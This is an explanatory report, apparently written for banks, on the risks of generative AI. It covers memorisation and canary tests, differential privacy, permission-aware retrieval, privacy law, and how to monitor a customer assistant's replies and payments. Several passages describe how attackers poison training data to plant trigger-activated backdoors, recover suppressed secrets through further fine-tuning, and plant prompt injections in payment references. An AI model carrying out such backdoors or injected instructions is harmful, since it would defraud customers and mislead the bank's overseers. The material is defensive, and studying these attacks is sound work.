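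The results varied greatly between models. Gemma 2 2B revealed 47% of the secrets that had appeared five times and 88% of those that had appeared ten times, compared with 16% and 64% for Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none after ten appearances but 62% after fifty. In a further test, the researchers trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at different levels of repetition, and it revealed none after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after fifty. This is good evidence that repetition itself caused the leaks.

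Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker link between how often personal data appears in training and how often a model reveals it. They used synthetic financial documents and real German hospital records to study personal data that appeared in the training inputs but was irrelevant to the answers. In one set of hospital records, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model revealed it.

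Their work also shows why a test needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. When the researchers supplied the preceding text and a name's first letter, a fine-tuned Llama model completed 91 names correctly. The original model, which had never seen the records, guessed 25 correctly.

### The canary test

A bank can test a fine-tuned model by planting a made-up secret, known as a canary, in the training data. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). Suppose the bank invents a customer with a random nine-digit identity number and adds the record to the fine-tuning set. After training, a tester uses the model to calculate how likely each possible nine-digit number is in that record, and ranks them from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

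exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion possible numbers, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, the second term is log₂(1) = 0, so the exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 19.9 bits, and an attacker who guessed in the model's order would need 1,000 attempts. A model not trained on the number would typically rank it near the middle, around 500 millionth, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

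A model with high exposure may still not output the secret in normal use, so testers should also try to extract it. When measuring exposure, they rarely rank all billion numbers because that takes too much computation. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each canary with 256 newly generated alternatives. Ranking first among them demonstrates only about 8 bits of exposure, so testers have to estimate higher values from the distribution of the model's scores.

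The result also depends on how the canary appears in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ran canary tests at OpenAI with Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' questions. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to identify what each customer wanted, which raised its accuracy from 56% to more than 91%. They also planted 64 canaries, each with a made-up customer name and a four-digit reference that the model had to include in its answer. The highest possible exposure was log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits.

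When the customer's question included the reference, the model learned to copy it from there, and half of the canaries still had an exposure below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When the researchers masked the reference in the question but left it in the answer, the model could only produce the reference by memorising it, and the median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

This may explain why Noor and Szep reached different conclusions about repetition. Noor's models had to produce secrets that were missing from the input, while Szep's didn't have to produce the names.

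It also suggests that fine-tuning the customer assistant on old chats is riskier than fine-tuning the loan-file reader to take income figures from pay slips, which mostly teaches it to copy. Employees' replies in those chats often contain facts they looked up elsewhere, such as the address for a new card. Redaction software can create the same problem if it masks an account number in the customer's message but misses it in the reply.

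Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries and on when it appears in training. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the others also appeared four times, but 13.3 bits when some appeared more often. In another test, canaries that appeared eight times reached 3.7 bits if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late. This pattern reversed when each example's effect on the model was gradually reduced during training. A bank should therefore plant several kinds of canaries, repeat them about as often as real customers' data and spread them through the training run.

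A model that rarely reveals personal data in testing may reveal more after further fine-tuning. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned people's email addresses and then become less likely to reveal them after further training. They fine-tuned these models on the models' own answers, without using any real private records. This raised the share of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had previously learned the addresses, but did not rise in a matched model that had never seen them. The attack was much weaker on random secrets than on email addresses, which often follow from a person's name.

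The same can happen with a supplier's model. Fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface caused it to output parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Banks should therefore repeat extraction tests after every round of fine-tuning and limit who can download or fine-tune a model trained on customer records.

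### Data poisoning

An attacker can also mount a backdoor attack by planting examples in the training data that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document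 contained some normal text, followed by a trigger and then random words.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest commercial models. It therefore does not show that 250 web pages could make a bank's assistant steal money. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the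 supplier's filters. Suppliers then train their models further, which can weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and later training on correct behaviour almost eliminated the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, went further by planting a harmful action that survived later training. They trained models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a folder name containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary user's request. For 93% of test requests, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

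This attack needed far more than 250 documents. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts each. However, the attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the most effective documents were ordinary prose, such as technical notes that stated the false rule as a fact. These would be hard for a filter to recognise.

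A bank cannot inspect its supplier's training data, but it can control its own fine-tuning sets, which take fewer examples to poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time. One contractor or employee could easily supply 90 examples, which would be less than 2% of a set of 5,000 conversations.

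Adding clean data does not help much, and it makes the poison harder to find. If a reviewer reads 100 examples chosen at random from a set of 10,000 that contains 90 poisoned ones, the chance of seeing at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰⁰ = 60%

In a set of 100,000, the chance falls to about 9%. The reviewer also has to recognise the example as poisoned. *PoisonForge* (2026) considers a subtler attack that needs no trigger phrase. The model inserts the attacker's chosen content whenever it performs a certain task. For instance, a bank's assistant might recommend a particular insurer each time a customer asks about home cover.

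Customers have less control over fine-tuning data than contractors do, because customers write the questions but not the answers. They could still influence which answers the bank uses if engineers automatically train on highly rated conversations. A bank can reduce the risk by recording who supplied each example, limiting the share that comes from any one person and having a second person approve additions. The payment limits described earlier also help protect against backdoors.

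### Lineage records and data removal

A lineage record shows where a dataset came from, what the bank has approved it for, how engineers changed it and which models have used it. With these records, a bank that discovers a dishonest contractor can find every model trained on that person's examples. FS-ISAC also recommends tagging free text with the names of the customers it concerns, so that the bank can find their data if they ask to have it deleted. Tagging old emails and call transcripts takes considerable work. The bank usually can't trace the supplier's own training data.

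Removing personal data before training is the most direct protection against memorisation, because a model cannot memorise what it never receives. Software can find account numbers by their format, but names and life events are harder to detect. A complaint about a bank's handling of a widow's mortgage in a small town may identify her even without her name. Aggressive removal also takes out details the model needs to learn the task.

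Removing duplicates takes fewer resources, and Noor and colleagues' results suggest that it can help a lot in some models. But software that deletes identical messages will miss a phone number that appears in ten different messages. To reduce that kind of repetition, a bank has to count how often each customer's details appear and cap the number.

Synthetic data can replace real records in some cases. FS-ISAC suggests it for early experiments but advises developers to consider real data for the version customers will use, since synthetic examples may lack the variety of real ones. If a model trained on customer records generates the synthetic data, the bank should check whether any real records appear in it.

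### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

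A smaller *ε* gives more protection. When *ε* is 0.1, including a record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance *δ*. When *ε* is 5, the limit is about 148 times, which is a weak formal guarantee.

At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the model, clips any change above a fixed size down to that size, and adds random noise to the total. Clipping stops one unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

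Noor and colleagues tested this with *ε* = 5 and could not extract any secrets from the four models, even secrets that had appeared 50 times. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed leaks in some models, but Gemma 3 1B revealed 83% of the secrets that appeared 50 times, compared with 62% after ordinary training.

The protection greatly reduced accuracy. The table shows results for sorting news articles by topic and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

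| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, private training | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on the second task, so VaultGemma learned nothing useful from private training on it. Larger models may lose less, but these tests do not show whether they do.

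Google used differential privacy when it first trained VaultGemma, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. A supplier's use of differential privacy in training therefore protects the supplier's data but not records that the bank adds later.

The definition also protects single records rather than the customers a bank wants to protect. If one person's details appear in 50 records, the guarantee for that person weakens to roughly 50 × *ε*, which is 250 in this experiment and meaningless in practice. The models leaked nothing in these tests, but the guarantee does not rule out leaks under a better attack. To give each customer a formal guarantee, a bank has to treat all of that customer's records as one unit, which normally requires more noise or less data per person.

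Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three alternatives. Differential privacy reduced one measure of leakage on hospital records by more than 60%, the best result of the four, but training was unstable. Methods that teach a finished model to withhold personal data gave more consistent results. However, they offer no mathematical guarantee, and the findings in *Sleeping Secrets* suggest that further fine-tuning may undo some of this suppression.

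### Retrieval that respects permissions

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a staff assistant on documents from its branches and its private bank, which serves wealthy clients. A branch employee is not allowed to read the private bank's documents, but the assistant has learned from them.

For every user, the model calculates

p(next token | *x*, *θ*)

where *x* is the text it receives and *θ* stands for its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights are the same for everyone. The bank can put "this user works in a branch" into *x*, and the model may then refuse to discuss private clients, but a user can try to get round that refusal with prompt injection. Engineers can't switch off the part of *θ* that came from the private bank's notes either, because training on both sets adjusted the same numbers. They could train a separate model for each group of users, but a large bank has too many combinations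 of permissions for this to be practical.

Permission-aware retrieval keeps the documents out of the weights. The model receives *x* + *R*(*u*), where *R*(*u*) contains only passages that user *u* may read. If the private bank's notes are in neither the training data nor the input, no wording can make the model reveal them. The process works as follows:

1. The employee logs in, and the bank's software gets the employee's identity from the login rather than from anything typed in the chat.
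2. The software looks up which documents that employee may read.
3. It searches only those documents for passages relevant to the question.
4. It checks the selected passages against the current permissions in the system they came from, because the retrieval store's copy may be out of date.
5. It adds the permitted passages to the model's input.

FS-ISAC distinguishes between coarse controls, which check access to a whole collection, and fine controls, which check access to individual pieces of data. Fine controls could let a branch employee see a customer's file but not the medical details in a hardship request. They need accurate labels on every document and more custom software than coarse controls do. FS-ISAC recommends both kinds but does not measure how well they work.

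Several mistakes can defeat the permissions. Engineers may save an answer written for a senior manager and show it to the next person who asks the same question. They may also add a summary of a restricted document to the store without the original's label. Some developers let the model read everything and tell it to leave out what the user should not see, which brings back the problem with *x*. The embeddings need protection too, since researchers at Cornell University showed in 2023 that they could often reconstruct short texts exactly from their embeddings.

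Retrieval also makes access easier to change. When an employee moves to another department, the bank can change that person's permissions the same day, whereas removing what a fine-tuned model has learned may require retraining it.

### Legal limits on the use of customer data

In the United States, the main privacy law for customers' financial data is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Its privacy rules require a bank to tell customers how it shares their nonpublic personal information. The bank must generally let customers opt out before it shares that information with an unaffiliated company. The opt-out requirement has exceptions for companies that provide services to the bank, but a company that receives data under an exception can generally use it only for the purpose that exception covers. An AI supplier can therefore process a customer's messages to run the assistant, but training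 its general models on them would probably go beyond that purpose. The bank's contract should specify whether the supplier may train on these messages, as the section on the written policy explains.

The Act's safeguards rules, which require the written security programme mentioned earlier, also require banks to oversee their service providers and dispose of customer information properly. Under the Federal Trade Commission's version, which covers many non-bank lenders, a lender must normally delete customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legal or legitimate business need to keep it. These duties apply to old fine-tuning sets as well as the account database. The rules do not mention model weights, but if a model can reproduce account numbers, the bank has good reason to protect its weights like customer records.

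Suspicious activity reports have stricter protection. US banks file these reports with the Treasury when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. A bank and its employees may not disclose a report, or any information that would reveal that one exists, except to certain authorities and in a few other cases. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime.

The customer assistant should therefore have no access to these reports through training or retrieval. Even a refusal to answer could reveal that a report exists. If the assistant usually explains why a payment is late but tells certain customers it cannot discuss the matter, those customers may guess why. The ban does not cover the underlying transactions, so the assistant can still show customers their own payments. A bank that wants a language model to help investigators draft reports should give that model its own separate store and logs,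 and take legal advice before sending the reports to an outside supplier.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a bank that collected personal data for one purpose can use it for another only if the two purposes are compatible, or if it has the customer's consent or a specific legal basis. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the likely effect on the person. Using chat transcripts to correct an assistant's mistakes is fairly close to their original purpose. Using loan applicants' pay slips to train a marketing model would be much harder to justify.

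The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company normally has one month to respond. A bank can refuse to erase records that the law requires it to keep, such as those for money-laundering checks. But this exception would not normally cover a second copy in a fine-tuning set, because the law doesn't require the bank to keep that copy.

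A bank can delete a customer's documents and embeddings from a retrieval store in minutes if its lineage records show where they are. It is less clear what the bank must do about a model already trained on those documents. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it by any means they might reasonably use. The board added that regulators could order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or the model itself.

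Extraction tests can support a claim of anonymity, but a test on the current model is weak evidence of what an attacker could recover after fine-tuning it further. A bank can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping personal data in retrieval stores and removing it from fine-tuning examples. If it must train on customer records, it can keep the original model and a clean copy of the fine-tuning set so that it can delete one customer's examples and retrain.

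## Monitoring what models say and do

Even if a bank limits the payments its customer assistant can make and keeps restricted data away from it, the bank still has to check what the assistant tells customers. The assistant can misstate a fee without being attacked, and a payment limit does not prevent this. Some checks run before a reply reaches the customer, and others run hours or days later.

### One reply, from draft to delivery

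Suppose a customer asks what it costs to repay a car loan early and whether to sell some shares to do it, and also asks the assistant to send $200 to a sister. The model first requests the payment. It then drafts a reply: the loan has no early repayment fee, the customer should sell the shares, and $200 has gone to the sister's account, whose full number it gives. The bank's software runs these checks before it sends anything:

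1. **Approval of the tool call.** The payment system confirms that the sister is a saved payee and that the amount is within the limits. Because the bank allows only $50 without confirmation, the customer approves the payment on a separate screen. The model learns the result only after this, so it does not report a payment that never happened.
2. **Personal-data scan.** Software searches the draft for account numbers and similar patterns and compares them with the records this customer may see. It shortens the sister's number to its last four digits. A stranger's number would stop the reply and alert the security team.
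3. **Comparison with source documents.** A groundedness checker, usually a second model, splits the draft into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the documents the assistant retrieved. The loan agreement sets a fee of 1% of the amount repaid, so the claim that there is no fee fails. The software asks the model for a new draft.
4. **Rules on prohibited advice.** A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, identifies the sentence about selling shares as a personal investment recommendation. The bank allows only its licensed advisers to make those, so the software offers an appointment instead.
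5. **Logging.** The software records the drafts, the results of the checks and the final reply before it sends that reply. A crash then cannot leave the customer with an answer that the bank has no record of.

A new draft has to go through the same checks, and after two or three failures the software should pass the conversation to an employee. Many chatbots display each word as the model produces it, so the customer sees the reply before the software can check it in full. A bank can make the customer wait until the whole reply has passed, or release it sentence by sentence and accept that the customer may read the first half before the second half fails.

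Other checks run later because they need more than one conversation. Staff read a sample of replies, and software looks for a sudden rise in rejected payments or in complaints about one product. These checks happen too late to stop a bad reply, but they can show which customers need a correction. They can also find errors that the groundedness checker misses, such as a reply that repeats last year's fee from an outdated help page. The checker passes that reply because it matches its source.

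The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring.

### The Singapore banks' handbook

For a list of such checks, banks can start with the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). DBS, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and other banks wrote it by drawing on more than thirty uses of generative AI, which they sorted into seven categories: coding, transcription, translation, document extraction and summaries, content creation, knowledge search, and process improvement.

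The handbook uses the word "guardrail" more broadly than usual, to include training and human review as well as software filters. It describes nine guardrails. Governance and training apply across the whole bank. The handbook works through the other eight for two categories:

| Guardrail | Document extraction and summaries | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and control | Compare the output with the source and redo irrelevant text | Test code for known security flaws |
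| Customised model design | Fine-tune on summaries written by people | Fine-tune on the bank's own well-built code |
| Red teaming | Try to get inaccurate summaries with leading questions | Try to get code with security flaws |
| Prompt design | Include examples of accurate summaries | Split a large job into parts |
| Monitoring and validation | Measure similarity to the source, and offensive language | Measure the code's efficiency and error rate |
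| Human review | Sample the summaries, or check all extracted data in very high-risk uses | Review all code before it goes live |
| User feedback | Let users report inaccurate summaries | Let users report faulty code |
| User transparency | Label AI summaries and warn that they may be wrong | Mark AI-written code with comments |

The handbook recommends few guardrails for simple internal tools and up to the full range for complex or customer-facing ones. A tool that directs customers to a form may need only periodic human oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need comprehensive review. The handbook advises banks not to deploy a tool that would not be worth its cost with proper controls. The loan-file reader would probably fall in the strictest group, since the handbook counts underwriting as high risk.

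The handbook excludes data leakage and cybersecurity, so a bank that adopts all nine guardrails still needs the personal-data scan and the payment controls. It also relies heavily on semantic similarity, which measures how close two passages are in meaning. "There is no early repayment fee" and "the early repayment fee is 1%" are close by that measure, although they contradict each other. The handbook does not report how often any of its guardrails fail.

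### How often the checks are wrong

Published tests suggest that groundedness checkers miss many errors. LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski released in 2025, is a small model that marks unsupported words in answers based on retrieved documents. On a public collection of answers that people had checked, it caught about 78% of those containing unsupported text. About 80% of the answers it flagged contained unsupported text.

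Detectors do worse on harder cases. For *FaithBench* (2025), Bao and colleagues collected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed and had experts mark the errors. Even the best detectors scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Neither test used bank documents, and newer models may do better, so a bank should test its checker on its own loan terms and help pages.

Classifiers that look for one forbidden subject can be more accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained two to block help with weapons such as nerve agents. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 24%. Four people still got past all eight stages of a public challenge.

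Investment advice is harder for a classifier to detect, because it must distinguish advice such as "sell your shares" from information such as "shares can lose value". Injection detectors can also be much weaker than these classifiers. Prompt Guard 2, for example, had a catch rate of 35%.

### When almost every alert is false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose a customer assistant has one million conversations in a month, 100 of which contain an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. It would produce 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

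| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alert is real is

P(attack | alert) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how common attacks are. Catching more attacks barely changes the result, since a detector that caught all 100 would still raise more than 99 false alerts for every real one. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary conversations.

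Reviewing 10,094 alerts at five minutes each would take 841 hours. That is full-time work for about six people, at 140 hours each per month, and nearly nine hours for each attack found.

A bank can reduce this by raising the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a conversation. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Staff would then spend 90 hours reviewing 1,080 alerts, of which 80 are real, but the bank would miss 15 more attacks.

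The right threshold depends on what an alert triggers. At the original setting, freezing an account after every alert would lock out nearly 10,000 innocent customers a month. An extra confirmation screen would delay them by a few seconds, so the bank can use a low threshold for the screen and a much higher one for freezing accounts.

Staged review keeps the low threshold but adds a second, slower check between the detector and the staff. If the second check forwards 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff see about 86 real alerts and 500 false ones. About 15% of the alerts they see are then real, and reviewing them all takes 49 hours.

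A second check on an alert works best if it uses different evidence from the first. A larger model that reads the same conversation may make the same mistakes (see "The arithmetic of layers"). Payment records are more independent, and an alert deserves a closer look if they show that the assistant also tried to pay someone who was not on the customer's list of payees.

Reading random conversations is a poor way to find attacks, because a monthly sample of 1,000 would contain one only about one month in ten. But if 2% of replies contain a factual error, the same sample would include about 20 errors, enough to show which topics cause errors.

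A groundedness checker's flags are also less reliable when unsupported text is rare. About a third of the answers in the LettuceDetect test contained unsupported text, and the results imply that the checker wrongly flagged about 10% of the good answers. If only 2% of a bank's replies contained unsupported text, about 13% of the checker's flags would be correct, compared with 80% in the test. The bank may accept that many false flags if the model simply writes a new draft each time, which costs little, but having an employee review each one would be expensive.

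### Human review and human supervision

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's examiner framework covers two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice depends on factors such as how serious and how reversible a mistake would be, and how many decisions the system makes.

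An underwriter can approve each of the loan-file reader's results before a credit decision. Staff can't read a million conversations before the replies go out, so they can only supervise most of what the customer assistant does. Supervision is a weak control over payments that arrive in seconds and that the bank may be unable to recall. The British regulator is also most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Staff have to approve those actions before the agent takes them.

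Approval helps only if reviewers notice mistakes, and there is good evidence that people trust automated advice too much. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

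More direct evidence comes from a study in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations (Gaudeul et al., 2024). They followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair one's. A lender therefore cannot rely on its underwriters to correct the racial gaps described earlier.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Staff who review the assistant's alerts work under similar conditions, since fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. Staged review may therefore improve their accuracy as well as save time.

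To help underwriters catch the model's errors, a lender can show the pay slip beside the extracted income, or ask underwriters for their own reading before revealing the model's. Either change should help. The lender can also plant files with known errors and count how many each reviewer catches. If underwriters catch only 7 of 20 planted errors, the lender knows that human review stops about a third of such errors and can strengthen the automatic checks.

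### Keeping useful logs without keeping everything

An investigator needs the full text the model read, the versions of the model and system prompt, the payment request, the result of each check and the name of anyone who gave an approval. Keeping all of this for every conversation can conflict with privacy law. The GDPR, for example, requires a company to limit personal data to what it needs for a given purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

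Banks and lenders also cannot delete everything quickly, because some records have minimum retention periods. US rules generally require a lender to keep the information it used to evaluate a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. A bank must keep evidence for two years that it followed the rules on electronic payments. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, including those that assess consumers' creditworthiness, once the Act's duties for those systems apply.

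As a compromise, the bank might keep two kinds of log. It would keep the full text for 90 days, encrypted and open only to investigators who record a reason for each search. It would then delete that text and keep a smaller record of the times, versions, check results and payment details. Transaction numbers can point to entries in the account database, so the log does not need its own copy. If a customer complains or the bank detects an attack, staff would put a hold on the relevant full logs before the 90 days run out. The bank would also have to keep any parts of the full log that the law requires for longer.

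Masking personal data in the logs can destroy evidence, because software that removes all free text from transactions would delete the payment reference containing the attack. A better method replaces each account number with a code that is always the same for that account. Investigators can then see that forty conversations involved one fraudster's account without seeing the customers' account numbers. The free text may still contain names, and a model that summarises the logs may follow an instruction in that text, so staff and software have to handle it carefully.

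The 90-day period in this example is a judgement. An attack that stays hidden for four months would leave investigators with only the smaller record. A bank can base the period on how long customers usually take to report a problem. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may also revisit its privacy choices when the model, the supplier or the purpose changes.

### Suspension and fallback

When monitoring detects an attack, the bank should be able to turn off part of the assistant. If the attack came through payment references, engineers can disable the payment function and stop the assistant from reading references while it continues to answer questions about branch hours. They need to shut it down completely only if they can't tell how far the problem extends. Someone on duty must have the authority to order a partial or complete shutdown at night without waiting for a committee.

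The Association of Banks in Singapore lists three possible fallbacks: a manual process, a backup model or an older version of the model. An older version helps if an update caused the problem, but it may do nothing against prompt injection, since the same attack may work on both versions. A bank needs to test a backup model from another supplier separately before relying on it.

Manual processes have limited capacity. An assistant with one million conversations a month has about 33,000 a day. If a shutdown leads a tenth of those customers to phone the bank and each call takes six minutes, the bank needs 330 extra hours of staff time every day. For more consequential systems, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may document and test these arrangements in advance. A test would show whether the call centre can handle the extra calls, and whether switching off the assistant also cancels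 payments it has requested but the payment system has not yet sent.

### Redress, and liability for what a chatbot says

The bank then has to find everyone affected, including customers who have not complained. With good logs, staff can search for every conversation that contained the fraudster's payment reference or the false statement about the fee. US rules on electronic payments generally give a bank 10 business days to investigate an error a customer reports, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime.

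The best-known case involving false statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), mentioned earlier. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied on time. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

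British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to show five things: the company owed a duty of care, its statement was false or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost money because of it. The tribunal found all five and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

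The tribunal held that the airline "is responsible for all the information on its website", whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Having the correct information on another page was no defence, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

That reasoning raises a problem for the handbook's suggestion to warn customers that AI summaries may be wrong and direct them to public web pages to check. A warning may make customers more careful, but a bank should not count on it to remove liability. The tribunal did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have helped, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing a copy.

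Moffatt v. Air Canada has limited legal force because it was decided by a small-claims tribunal. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The tribunal's test of reasonable care is still useful to a bank. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A bank would have a stronger defence if it compared each reply with its loan terms and could prove this from its logs. Logs would also help establish what the chatbot said. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and a bank without its own record would have little evidence to dispute one.

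American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The growth rate is high partly because the starting point was very low, since few companies used generative AI in 2021.

### Whom the bank has to notify

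An incident can trigger several duties to notify regulators and customers, each with its own deadline:

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts banking, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred |
| US guidance on customer information | Unauthorised access to sensitive customer information | As soon as possible for the regulator, and for customers if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible |
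| EU's GDPR | A breach of personal data that poses a risk to people | 72 hours after the company becomes aware of it |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it |

The first notification duty comes from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). It applies only if an incident causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The incident must also materially disrupt or degrade, or be reasonably likely to materially disrupt or degrade, at least one of the following: the bank's operations or its service to a material portion of its customers; a business line whose failure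 would cost the bank material revenue, profit or value; or operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

If the assistant reveals one customer's balance to a stranger, the bank may have to notify that customer, but the 36-hour rule would almost certainly not apply. The rule would probably not apply either if the bank switched off the assistant for a day, as long as customers could still use the app and branches. It probably would apply if an attack forced the bank to suspend all online payments.

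The 36 hours begin when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred, rather than when the attack starts. The agencies had proposed to start the period when a bank "believed in good faith" that one had occurred, but some commenters asked for a more objective standard. A bank should decide in advance who makes the determination, because unclear responsibility could delay it for days.

A bank service provider has a separate duty to tell each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, a material disruption of four hours or more. This would cover a long outage, but not an unannounced change that made a supplier's model easier to manipulate. The bank would have to detect that through its own monitoring.

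## What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors check whether banks are financially sound and obey the law. In the United States, the OCC supervises national banks, which include most of the largest lenders. State agencies supervise the banks they charter, alongside either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners from these agencies read a bank's records, question its staff and can tell it to fix the problems they find. By early December 2026, none of the three federal agencies appeared to have issued a binding rule specifically for generative AI. Banks therefore have to work out what general laws require of a chatbot, using guidance that changed considerably during the year.

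### SR 11-7 and its replacement

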